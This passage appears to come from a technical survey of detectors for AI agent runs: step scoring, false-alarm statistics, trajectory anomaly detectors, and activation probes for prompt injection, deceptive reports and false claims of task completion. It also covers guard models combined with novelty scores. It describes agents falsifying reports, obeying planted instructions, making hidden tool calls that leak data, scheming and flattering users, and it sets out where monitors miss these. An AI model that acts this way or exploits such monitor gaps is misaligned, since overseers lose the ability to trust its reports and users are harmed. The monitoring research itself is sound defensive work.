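| Whole run | A plan that doesn't suit the task, work that continues after the task is finished | One odd step among many |

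Scoring a transcript in small units gives earlier warnings and shows a reviewer where to look. A score for the whole run is available only at the end, unless the detector rescores the unfinished run after every step. A detector can also score each step in the context of earlier steps, as the counting method does. Monitors that read the agent's hidden states can do this too, because those states reflect the earlier text.

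### Combining the step scores

To decide whether to stop a run, a system usually has to reduce its step scores to one number. Common choices are the mean, the maximum and a running sum. The running sum, known as CUSUM, adds up how far the scores exceed their usual level:

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

The score of step *t* is *s*ₜ, the average score of ordinary steps is *m*, and the allowance for normal variation is *k*. In the invented runs below, *m* is 1.0, *k* is 0.5, and each step scores 1.0 unless the table gives another value.

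| Run | Mean | Maximum | Highest running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 steps, one scoring 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 50 steps, one scoring 6.0 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 steps, the last five scoring 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Originals deleted too early, each step scored separately | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The mean dilutes a single odd step, as it does with perplexity. The maximum keeps that step visible, but also reacts to a single strange file name. The running sum is most useful when several steps in a row are slightly unusual, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the ordinary level. If ordinary steps really average 1.6, the sum grows by 0.1 per step and reaches 20 after 200 steps, although nothing has gone wrong. None of the three can detect the early deletion, because it doesn't affect the separate step scores.

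Studies of agents' uncertainty have compared similar methods, but to predict failure rather than detect novelty. *GRUET* (2026) tried the average over all turns, the scores at the start or end of a run, and the highest scores. It found that such simple statistics could help separate correct from incorrect attempts at software tasks. Predicting failure early is harder. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), no uncertainty measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 after 90% of it. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, reached 0.85 only once the run was complete. Six ways of combining the confidence scores over time barely improved the early predictions.

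### How false alarms accumulate

Checking every step multiplies the chances of a false alarm, just as checking every window of a long text does. If each normal step has a probability *a* of triggering one, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵀ

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate per step flags 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% of normal 50-step runs. To flag only 1% of these runs, the rate per step has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02%, which is about one false alarm in every 5,000 normal steps.

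| Length of run | Normal runs flagged at 1% per step | Normal runs flagged at 0.02% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 50 steps | 39.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 steps | 86.6% | 3.9% |

A team would need about 100,000 normal steps to estimate a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per step from even 20 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to keep the rate that low also makes real anomalies harder to detect.

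### When steps depend on each other

The steps of a real run are seldom independent. An odd file name may stay in the agent's context and raise the scores of several steps in a row, so false alarms cluster in fewer runs. If they always come in blocks of five steps, a 50-step run has about ten independent chances of a false alarm instead of 50. The share of normal runs flagged then falls from 39.5% to 9.6%, although the rate per step is still 1%. At that rate, the share can range from 1%, if an alarm at one step means an alarm at all of them, to 50%, if no run has more than one false alarm.

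Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a formula for two steps. They apply it to the probability that both steps succeed, but it works equally well for the probability that both pass without a false alarm:

P(no alarm) = *q*₁*q*₂ + ρ √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) √(*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of no alarm at each step, and ρ is the correlation between the steps. When both probabilities are 0.99, the chance of a false alarm is 2.0% with no correlation, 1.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 1.0% with a perfect correlation. For runs of more than two steps, the correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine this chance.

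Lin and colleagues also measured dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Successful steps tended to occur together for both models they tested, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of the whole run. If false alarms cluster in the same way, the 39.5% figure is too high for real agents, but finding out by how much requires testing the detector on whole runs.

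A team can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole runs. It scores a collection of normal runs, records the highest step score in each, and chooses a threshold that only 1% of these maxima exceed. This method doesn't assume that steps are independent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with a statistical guarantee, provided that new normal runs come from the same distribution as the collection. By its formula, a team needs at least 299 normal runs to be 95% sure of a false alarm rate of 1% or less. The guarantee applies to the rate averaged over all normal runs, so long runs may still trigger more false alarms than short ones.

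In one test, a separate model estimated after each step whether an agent would answer a question correctly. Stopping a run whenever the estimate fell below 0.4 was supposed to stop at most 40% of successful runs, but it stopped 60%. A threshold based on whole runs stopped only 12% of successful runs, but it caught 36% of failing runs, compared with 84% for the 0.4 threshold. The full method, which also learns how scores develop in successful and failed runs, caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones.

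### TrajAD and its damaged runs

Detectors for agent runs need abnormal runs for testing, and often for training too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, create them by damaging good ones. Their dataset, TrajBench, starts with demonstrations of 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a step, preferably in the middle of the run, and insert an error.
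2. Have a language model write the rest of the run so that it follows from the error.
3. Label the run as abnormal and record where the error is.

The errors fall into three groups. Some make the task fail, for example through faulty reasoning or a call to the wrong tool. Others add loops or detours but still let the agent finish. In the third group, the agent carries on after the task is finished or has become impossible. TrajBench pairs each damaged run with its original, which gives 63,484 runs in total. Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with the type of error in 96.2% and with its location in 94.5%.

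Liu and colleagues made the detector, also called TrajAD, by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on this data. It reads a run, labels it normal or abnormal, and identifies the first wrong step. The table compares it with models that were given instructions but not fine-tuned for the task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal runs, where F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall with equal weight.

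| Detector | Macro-F1 | Error located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, instructions only | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

A detector gets credit for locating an error only if it names the right step and its description of the error roughly matches the true one. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. The location matters because the agent is meant to return to the point just before the error and try again. In nearly half of the abnormal runs, TrajAD would miss the error or send the agent back to the wrong place.

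To test TrajAD on unfamiliar tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a version without the simulated physical tasks. Its macro-F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost as high as the 83.8% for a version trained on all tasks. Accuracy in locating errors differed more, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%. Detection therefore transferred well to new tasks, but the test errors were of the same three types as the training errors and came from the same procedure.

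### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a detector mainly on normal runs. A small text-embedding model turns the task and each step into vectors. A recurrent network then processes the steps in order, updating a single vector of 128 numbers as it goes. This vector serves two purposes, each with its own training loss.

The contrastive loss teaches the network to match runs with tasks. It makes the vector of a run similar to the vector of its own task and different from those of other tasks. The reconstruction loss teaches it what normal runs look like. A second recurrent network tries to rebuild the original sequence of steps from the 128 numbers, and the loss is the squared error of the result. The total is

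*L* = max(0, *d*(task, own run) − *d*(task, other run) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where *d* is the distance between two vectors. The contrastive part reaches zero when the other run is at least 1 unit further from the task than the correct run is. A sensible sequence of steps for the wrong task should do badly on the contrastive part, and a jumbled sequence should do badly on reconstruction. Both parts contributed in Advani's tests. F1 on validation data was 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.92 with both.

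Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 normal runs from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. To create abnormal runs for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into held-out runs. For example, an agent changing a customer's phone plan also searched for new apps to download. Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. The best of three standard unsupervised detectors, which averaged the step vectors, reached 0.69, barely above the 0.67 that flagging every run would score on a test set that is half abnormal.

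Advani is probably right that averaging hides odd steps, but differences in length may have made the test easier for a detector that processes the steps in sequence. In both example pairs in the paper, the abnormal run is two steps longer than the normal one. Comparing that detector with one that only counts steps would show how much length matters.

The precision and recall figures imply that Trajectory Guard flagged roughly 10% of normal Galileo runs and 4% to 5% of normal AgentAlign runs. It did worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.87 for runs of 11 or more steps compared with 0.96 for runs of two to five. Advani attributes this to compressing the whole sequence into 128 numbers. The detector's advantage over the language models that Advani used as judges is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while they took more than 550. The best of these judges had an F1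 of 0.95 on the combined data, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

Advani also tested the detector on runs that GPT-5 had not altered. It flagged 86% of 3,802 abnormal runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of logs from systems with several agents. Neither test included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The runs also came from sources new to the detector, so it may have reacted to an unfamiliar format instead of the failures. Testing it on normal runs from the same two sources would show whether it did.

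### Novelty or known errors

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines anomaly detection as finding departures from "normal or expected" behaviour, but these two criteria can give different results. For example, pointless loops may be normal in an agent's logs even though a developer doesn't expect them, while a clever shortcut may be a good way to do the job even if it never appears in the logs.

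TrajAD learned to detect known kinds of error from labelled examples, and its training did not reward it for flagging a run merely because it was unfamiliar. Trajectory Guard is closer to OOD detection because its network learns only from normal runs. However, Advani used GPT-5's abnormal runs to choose the settings and the threshold, so the results show how well it detects kinds of anomaly that Advani had already seen.

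Neither test measures how often a detector raises false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar runs. The normal runs in TrajBench come from the same demonstrations as the training data, and those in Trajectory Guard come from the same two collections as its training data. A detector could do well on both tests and still flag every correct run that uses a new tool. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, that had a false positive rate of 66.7% on benign data.

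Synthetic errors may also contain clues that real ones lack. In TrajBench, a language model writes the end of every abnormal run but leaves the normal runs untouched, so a detector might learn to recognise that model's style. To check, one could have the same model rewrite the ends of normal runs without adding an error. A detector that flagged these too would be reacting to the rewriting. Advani mentions a similar risk of circularity in using GPT-5 to create the anomalies.

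### Letting agents make their own mistakes

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids inserted errors by giving teams of agents escape-room problems with known answers. The agents choose a puzzle, separate the real clue from decoys, solve a mathematics or programming problem, read an instrument and use the results to update the room. Software generates the rooms and their answers together, so it can check every action without a human or a language model as judge. It can also generate new rooms and run them with newer models to keep the benchmark up to date.

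Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about 20% of which were wrong. The best results depended heavily on how much information the detectors had about past errors.

| Examples available for training | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| Normal actions and 5% of the labelled errors | 0.80 |
| All labels | 0.88 |

Of these methods, training only on normal actions is the closest to OOD detection. Its best AUROC was 0.70, much weaker than the results for TrajAD and Trajectory Guard, though the measures and tasks differ. One reason may be that mistakes are often neither rare nor strange. When GPT-4.1 ran the agents, only 41.5% of the final updates to a puzzle were correct. A detector that used this system's ordinary traffic as its reference set would treat wrong updates as typical.

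The detectors also caught mistakes that led to others less often than the mistakes that followed. They were generally less likely to catch the first mistake in such a chain than a similar isolated mistake, although the difference was at most 4 percentage points. For detectors trained on all the labels, recall was 12 points higher on mistakes in the middle of a chain than on isolated ones. Choosing which puzzle to attempt next, which requires planning across the whole room, was the hardest action to monitor, with an average AUROC of 0.51, about the same as chance.

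### Faults with a known starting point

Mittag and colleagues study a much simpler agent, a small neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander. Because it is so simple, they can introduce nine kinds of fault at a known moment, step 166 of runs with up to 500 steps. They add some faults, such as noisy or delayed sensor readings, to recordings of normal runs. They have to introduce others, such as a stuck engine, while the agent is flying, because these change where the spacecraft goes and therefore what the agent observes afterwards.

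Many detectors gave higher scores late in a run than early on, even when there was no fault. On normal runs, one detector separated late steps from early steps with an AUROC of 0.81. Comparing the steps before and after a fault would therefore make such a detector look much better than it is. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each step after the fault with the same step number in a normal run that started under identical conditions. With this correction, that detector's average AUROC across the nine faults fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

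The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.87, learned to predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and used the prediction error as its score. A detector that used statistics over a moving window scored 0.84, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.65. The running sum scored 0.50, although the researchers had expected it to suit gradual faults. Delayed sensor readings were difficult for every detector, and the best AUROC was 0.70. Each delayed reading is a normal reading that arrives at the wrong time, like the early deletion in the archive example.

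A high AUROC did not guarantee an early alarm. When a fault exaggerated the spacecraft's movements, the prediction-error detector had an AUROC of 0.93, but its alarm came 297 steps after the fault on average, out of a possible 334. The detector's alarm threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data, so most abnormal steps scored below that threshold. The moving-window detector had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.90 but raised the alarm after 27 steps. For an agent that can delete files, the earlier alarm would matter far more than the small difference in AUROC.

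## Reading activations during agent runs

The methods below all use probes to score an agent's steps from a language model's hidden states instead of from the text alone.

### Live and replayed activations

An operator who runs the model can copy its hidden states while the agent works, which adds little delay. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured the delay from copying one layer of a 7-billion-parameter agent. It was too small to detect for one request at a time and 0.067% for batches of eight. Reading the states live can also produce a score before the agent acts, so the operator can still stop it.

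Closed models don't give users access to their activations. The alternative is to replay the transcript by feeding it in order through an open-weight model and saving that model's hidden states. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replayed runs by Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash in this way.

Replay shows how the second model represents the transcript, not what happened inside the agent. Suppose two agents write the same false report. One misread an error message, while the other represented the failure correctly and hid it. If the transcripts match word for word, replay gives both runs the same score. A replay probe can notice that a report contradicts a tool result, but it can't recover anything the agent left out of the text. (Replaying an open agent's exact tokens through its own weights does reproduce its live hidden states, apart from rounding.)

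Gao points out that a fixed model computes its hidden states from the text it reads, so activations read during a run contain no information about the outcome that an ideal classifier couldn't get from the same text. A probe on those activations may still do better than a real text classifier, because the model has already done much of the interpretation.

### Activation deltas

An agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions that someone has planted there, an attack called prompt injection. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use the term task drift for cases where outside content makes a model depart from the user's task. Their method compares hidden states before and after the model reads the content:

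1. Put the user's task into a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and save the last token's vector.
2. Put the task and the outside text into the same template, and save the last token's vector again.
3. Subtract the first vector from the second. The result is the activation delta.
4. Use a linear probe to classify the delta as clean or poisoned.

The model never writes the list, so the method doesn't depend on an honest answer.

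An invented example shows why subtraction can help. Suppose one coordinate of the vector is 6 after a request for a summary and 0 after a request for a translation. An ordinary document adds 0.5 to it, and a document with a planted instruction adds 4. The harmless summary then looks more suspicious than the poisoned translation on raw values (6.5 versus 4), but less suspicious on deltas (0.5 versus 4).

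Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network that maps each of the two sets of activations to a point, so that the two points are close together for clean text and far apart for poisoned text. They use the distance between the points as the score.

The training data pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with a question or a generic task such as translation. In the poisoned copies, the researchers inserted another task at the start, middle or end of the paragraph. None of these inserted tasks was an attack. The test set added longer documents, user prompts with two requests, and new kinds of planted instructions, including harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training).

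On each of six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at its best layer. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, AUROC fell from 0.994 at layer 15 to 0.933 at the last layer. On the same test set, a probe on Phi-3 14B scored 0.996, compared with 0.974 for Prompt Guard and 0.988 for Prompt Shields, two classifiers built to detect prompt injection.

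### What the deltas respond to

One experiment tested whether the probe reacts to any question in a document. The poisoned texts contained an instruction to answer a question, while the clean texts contained the same question in ordinary prose ("you may be wondering"). AUROC was only 0.58 at layer 7 of Phi-3 3.8B, but 0.99 or higher from layer 15 onwards. At the deeper layers, the probe could therefore distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a mention of the same question.

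The probe transferred less well to a private collection of about 13,000 examples that included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, unusual encodings, code and tool use. Its AUROC there was 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. Prompt Guard scored 0.728 on the same collection.

Harmless documents can also produce large deltas. When the user asked for a summary of a real chat log, the average distance on Mixtral 8x7B was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for poisoned text. Chat logs are full of instructions that users once gave to a chatbot, and a strongly worded prompt telling the model to ignore them brought the distance down to 0.54. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as evidence that the distance tracks what the model treats as an instruction. In a service that summarises chat logs, false alarms may therefore depend on the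 wording of the system prompt.

Distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the planted task, so an alarm does not mean that the attack worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what the activations capture, and they suspect that very long planted instructions could weaken the signal.

All these tests use a single block of outside text. The paper suggests treating each turn of a longer conversation the same way, but its experiments do not cover runs in which an agent reads dozens of tool results.

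### Will the agent obey?

Gao's main experiment comes closer to a real agent run. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with tools encounter planted instructions. After a Qwen2.5-7B agent has read a poisoned tool result, a probe reads the model's hidden states just before its next move and predicts whether the agent will carry out the planted instruction. Every run contains an injection, so detecting injections alone wouldn't help with this prediction. The probe uses ordinary activations instead of deltas, so the results don't directly test Abdelnabi and colleagues' method.

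The agent attempted each case ten times, with different random choices. Gao turns the scores into alarms as follows:

1. For each case, take the highest score among the attempts where the agent stayed safe. If it exceeds the threshold, the case counts as a false alarm.
2. Take the highest score among the attempts where the agent obeyed the injection. If it exceeds the threshold, the case counts as a detection. A case with both kinds of attempt enters both calculations.
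3. Set the threshold on separate cases, using only the highest safe scores. Choose the lowest of these scores that keeps the false alarm rate within the limit with 95% confidence.
4. If even the highest score can't meet this condition, set no threshold and raise no alarms.

Step 4 applies when there are too few safe cases. A 5% limit on the share of safe cases that exceed the threshold requires at least 59 independent cases. If the true share were higher than 5%, the chance that none of *m* cases exceeded the threshold would be less than 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at *m* = 59. A 10% limit requires at least 29 cases. AgentDojo supplied 100 safe cases, so the threshold was the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit.

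Gao applied the same procedure to McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, to predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request, and to predicting a browser agent's failures. The table shows the results on each test set using activations alone. About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test also appear in the training data. On the rest, recall was slightly lower, at 70.7% for the 5% limit and 76.6% for the 10% limit.

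| What the probe predicts | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms; recall | 10% limit: false alarms; recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 0.94 | 1.0%; 50.0% | 2.0%; 64.6% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 1.8%; 71.9% | 8.7%; 77.8% |
| Agent obeys injection, last token | 0.80 | 0%; 5.3% | 18.7%; 52.6% |
| Agent obeys injection, average over tokens | 0.92 | 0%; 0% | 0%; 10.5% |
| Browser agent fails | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

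The fourth row has the largest gap between AUROC, which was 0.92, and recall, which was zero in 38 cases. The two figures measure different things, because AUROC compares single attempts while recall counts cases. The threshold was also evidently too high for the new cases, since it produced no false alarms at either limit. With the last token's vector, a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases was too low and produced them in 18.7%. This would happen about 0.2% of the time if the old and new cases came from the same distribution.

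Setting a threshold for even the looser limit requires 29 independent groups of safe tasks, and the browser test had only 23. It therefore could not raise an alarm, which is the only reason its false alarm rate was zero.

### What survives

Gao also tests whether activations add anything to a monitor that reads the text available at the same moment. Adding them raised recall at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2% on high-stakes conversations and from 61.3% to 71.9% on refusals. It brought no gain on AgentDojo, where the text monitor caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% limit and the combined monitor caught one. At the 10% limit, both monitors caught the same 22.

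Even the two successes fell short of the 80% recall at both limits that Gao required for a working alarm, so none of the four qualifies as validated. Gao chose that threshold, and a developer might accept lower recall. Gao concludes that activations have some predictive value in those two settings, and that in the two agent settings they contain a readable signal but have no proven advantage over text.

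The AgentDojo test had only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, below the planned minimum of 40, and covered one type of attack. All the detections at the 5% limit came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. Grouping ten attempts also affects the result. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and set new thresholds, the combined monitor's recall at the 5% limit was 14.3% instead of 2.6%, but there were only 14 positive cases.

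One exploratory result shows why AUROC alone is not enough for choosing a probe. Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit failed.

### False reports in replayed runs

*AgentDecept* tests whether agents report their work honestly. It contains 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated apps, each with some pressure to mislead, such as an order from an authority or a broken tool. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing, and told the user it had deleted all eligible threads. This is the same kind of failure as in the "Gym Beats" playlist example.

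A language model judge compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The judge labelled a report as falsification if it contained an explicit false claim, concealment if it omitted an important fact, and equivocation if it was evasive about a known problem. Zhang, Yan and colleagues then trained one probe per label on the replayed hidden states. Each probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest of these.

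| Target | Deceptive runs | Other runs | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The percentages in the column headings are false positive rates per turn, measured on neutral turns. Recall is per run. At the 2% setting, the falsification probe caught 21 of 37 runs, which is compatible with a true recall from about 40% to 73%.

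The result may also be optimistic, because the paper's description of the probes doesn't mention separate training and test runs. There were few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write more. The same model was the judge, so the probe may partly have learned patterns specific to that model.

### Why AUROC misleads for rare events

An AUROC of 0.979 is compatible with a recall of 18.9% because AUROC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and most of that range is useless to an operator. A detector that caught nothing at false positive rates up to 2% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98.

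This matters most when positives are rare. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 runs, of which 50 contain a falsified report. With a recall of 56.8%, the probe catches about 28 of them. If it also flags 2% of the other 9,950 runs, it raises 199 false alarms, and only about one alarm in eight is correct. A falsification rate of 0.5% is plausible, since the judge found deception in only 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and in none of Claude Opus 5's, even when the models were under deliberate pressure.

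The false positive rate per run may be higher than 2%, because Zhang, Yan and colleagues set the threshold on individual turns and runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, 28% of honest runs would trigger an alarm. But if the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, the rate is at most about 5%. That AUROC means that an honest run scores higher than a deceptive one in only 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of deceptive runs score below the threshold, so each honest run above it scores higher than at least 43.2% of deceptive runs, and 0.021 / 0.432 is about 5%. Either false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold scored unusually high. If 5% of honest runs were flagged, only about one alarm in 19 would be correct.

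### Live detection of false completion

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower failure, in which an agent claims to have completed a task when it has not. During the run, a probe reads hidden states from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. At each step, it combines three vectors taken from the end of the model's input: the vector from the first step, a weighted average from the last few steps, and the vector from the current step. It can therefore produce a score before the agent writes its final report.

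The AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.93. The best language model judges scored 0.83 to 0.84, but the two models used as judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, are no longer among the strongest.

The design of the dataset leaves a simpler explanation for part of this result. All 940 false reports come from tasks that the researchers made impossible, for example by breaking the tool that reads a file. Of the 2,270 faithful runs, 1,431 come from a separate set of solvable tasks written by GPT-5.5, and 839 are honest reports of failure on the impossible ones. A probe that only recognised impossible tasks would rank every success correctly and do no better than chance on the honest failures. Its AUROC would be

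(1,431 × 1 + 839 × 0.5) / 2,270 = 0.82

The probes did better than that. If the test runs had the same mix as the whole dataset, the probes must have separated false reports from honest failures with AUROCs of at least 0.75 to 0.83, even if they ranked every success perfectly. This suggests a real signal, but the AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 probably overstate how well the probes detect false reports specifically. The probes also transferred unevenly. When Xu and colleagues held out all web-retrieval tasks, the probe on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. Adding four labelled examples of each outcome under each system prompt raised it to 0.84.

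When the score exceeds 0.5, the system tells the agent to check its claims against the record. When the system prompt urged the agent not to give up, this instruction cut the rate of false reports from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B. Xu and colleagues compared the method with changes to the system prompt, but not with giving the same instruction in every run, so the instruction may account for more of the improvement than the probe does. They also tested the method only on impossible tasks, where stopping to admit failure is always right. False alarms on solvable tasks could do harm. Gao cites a study in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower agents' success rates when a system acted on its warnings.

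### Which methods need examples of misbehaviour

None of these four probes learns its score from normal runs alone. They differ in how hard the labelled examples are to get.

| Method | Whose hidden states | Examples needed to train the score | How the threshold is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation deltas (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | The model's own | Clean texts and copies with an inserted task | Not fixed for the AUROC tests |
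| AgentDojo probe (Gao) | The agent's own | Runs in which the agent obeyed or ignored an injection | Safe attempts only |
| Deception probes (Zhang, Yan and colleagues) | A second model's | Honest and deceptive reports, some of them synthetic | Neutral turns only |
| Completion probe (Xu and colleagues) | The agent's own | Faithful and unfaithful runs, with false reports labelled by hand | Fixed at 0.5 |

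Activation deltas are the easiest to label, because software can insert a task into any document and no one has to wait for an agent to misbehave. They would also be the easiest to turn into an OOD score, because a developer could fit a Mahalanobis distance to the deltas of clean documents without any poisoned examples. Judging by the chat logs, the detector would probably flag harmless documents full of instructions unless the reference set included such logs.

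Setting a threshold using only safe runs is simpler, but it controls only the false alarm rate. Gao's AgentDojo threshold for a 5% false alarm limit met that limit on new cases but missed at least 36 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection. A developer needs some examples of the misbehaviour to discover such misses.

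## Combining detectors and setting the alarm threshold

A system can base its alarms on a combined score from a guard model and an OOD detector. Feng and colleagues test such combinations on their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

### A training set with deliberate gaps

Testing how an existing guard model handles new kinds of failure is hard because its developers have usually trained it on a vast safety dataset. Researchers would first have to find failures missing from that data, and the developers would probably then add those to the training data for the next version. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset, so they know which kinds of failure it leaves out.

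The guard training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training assistants. A language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and a judge model scored the results to sort them into safe and unsafe. Detectors may use only this data, a second set of 533,620 general instruction-following examples, and a pretrained model.

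Each of the seven test sets contains a kind of failure that is absent from the training data. The prompts are also unfamiliar in the first four sets, while in the last three they resemble the training prompts and only the replies are new.

| Held-out failure | Conversations | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | Answers a harmful request disguised by a cipher, role play or similar trick |
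| Missing tools | 1,458 | Invents a tool, or claims that a failed call succeeded |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | Secretly makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to someone |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | Writes code with a security hole |
| Scheming | 1,006 | Plans in its written reasoning to harm the user without detection |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Flatters the user and endorses bad ideas |
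| Controlling | 1,499 | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices |

A language model judge searched samples of the guard's training data for each failure. It flagged matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of conversations for six of the failures and in 7.8% for "controlling". Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge. If some of the "controlling" matches are real, the test set for that failure is more familiar to the guard than the others.

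### Adding the scores

The combined score is a weighted sum:

S(*x*) = S_guard(*x*) + λ S_OOD(*x*)

The weight λ must also correct for scale, because typical Mahalanobis distances in the benchmark range from 50 to 100 and guard scores are much smaller. The example below uses invented scores and λ = 0.1.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe chat | −4 | 60 | 2.0 |
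| Familiar kind of harmful reply | 3 | 65 | 9.5 |
| False claim after a failed tool call | −3 | 95 | 6.5 |
| Harmless joke in Swahili | −5 | 120 | 7.0 |
| Insecure code | −8 | 100 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 5, the system flags the second, third and fourth conversations. It misses the insecure code because the guard classifies the code as safe with such high confidence that its score cancels the large distance. A system that raised an alarm whenever either score was high would catch this case, but it would have to split its allowance of false alarms between the two scores.

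Feng and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 1% and choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. A larger λ gives more weight to novelty, but if λ is too large, the distance outweighs the guard's output on those conversations. The rule uses no examples of the held-out failures, so λ isn't tuned to them.

The choice of hidden states was less well protected against overfitting. The paper compares six versions of the Mahalanobis detector, using hidden states from either the pretrained model or the guard model and three ways of condensing the token vectors. Across the seven held-out sets, five versions raised the guard's average recall by only 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. The sixth, which uses the guard model's last token, raised it by 6.8 points and became the standard version. It plausibly works better because the guard learns to classify conversations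 from that token. But the paper compares the versions on the held-out failures themselves, so the 6.8-point gain may be somewhat optimistic.

### Results by type of failure

The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
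| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of these seven** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

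The paper reports higher averages, 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors, because it includes the familiar unsafe conversations in the last row. That row doesn't measure performance on new kinds of failure, and the rule for choosing λ prevents its score from falling. The seven-set averages here are a separate calculation from the paper's figures.

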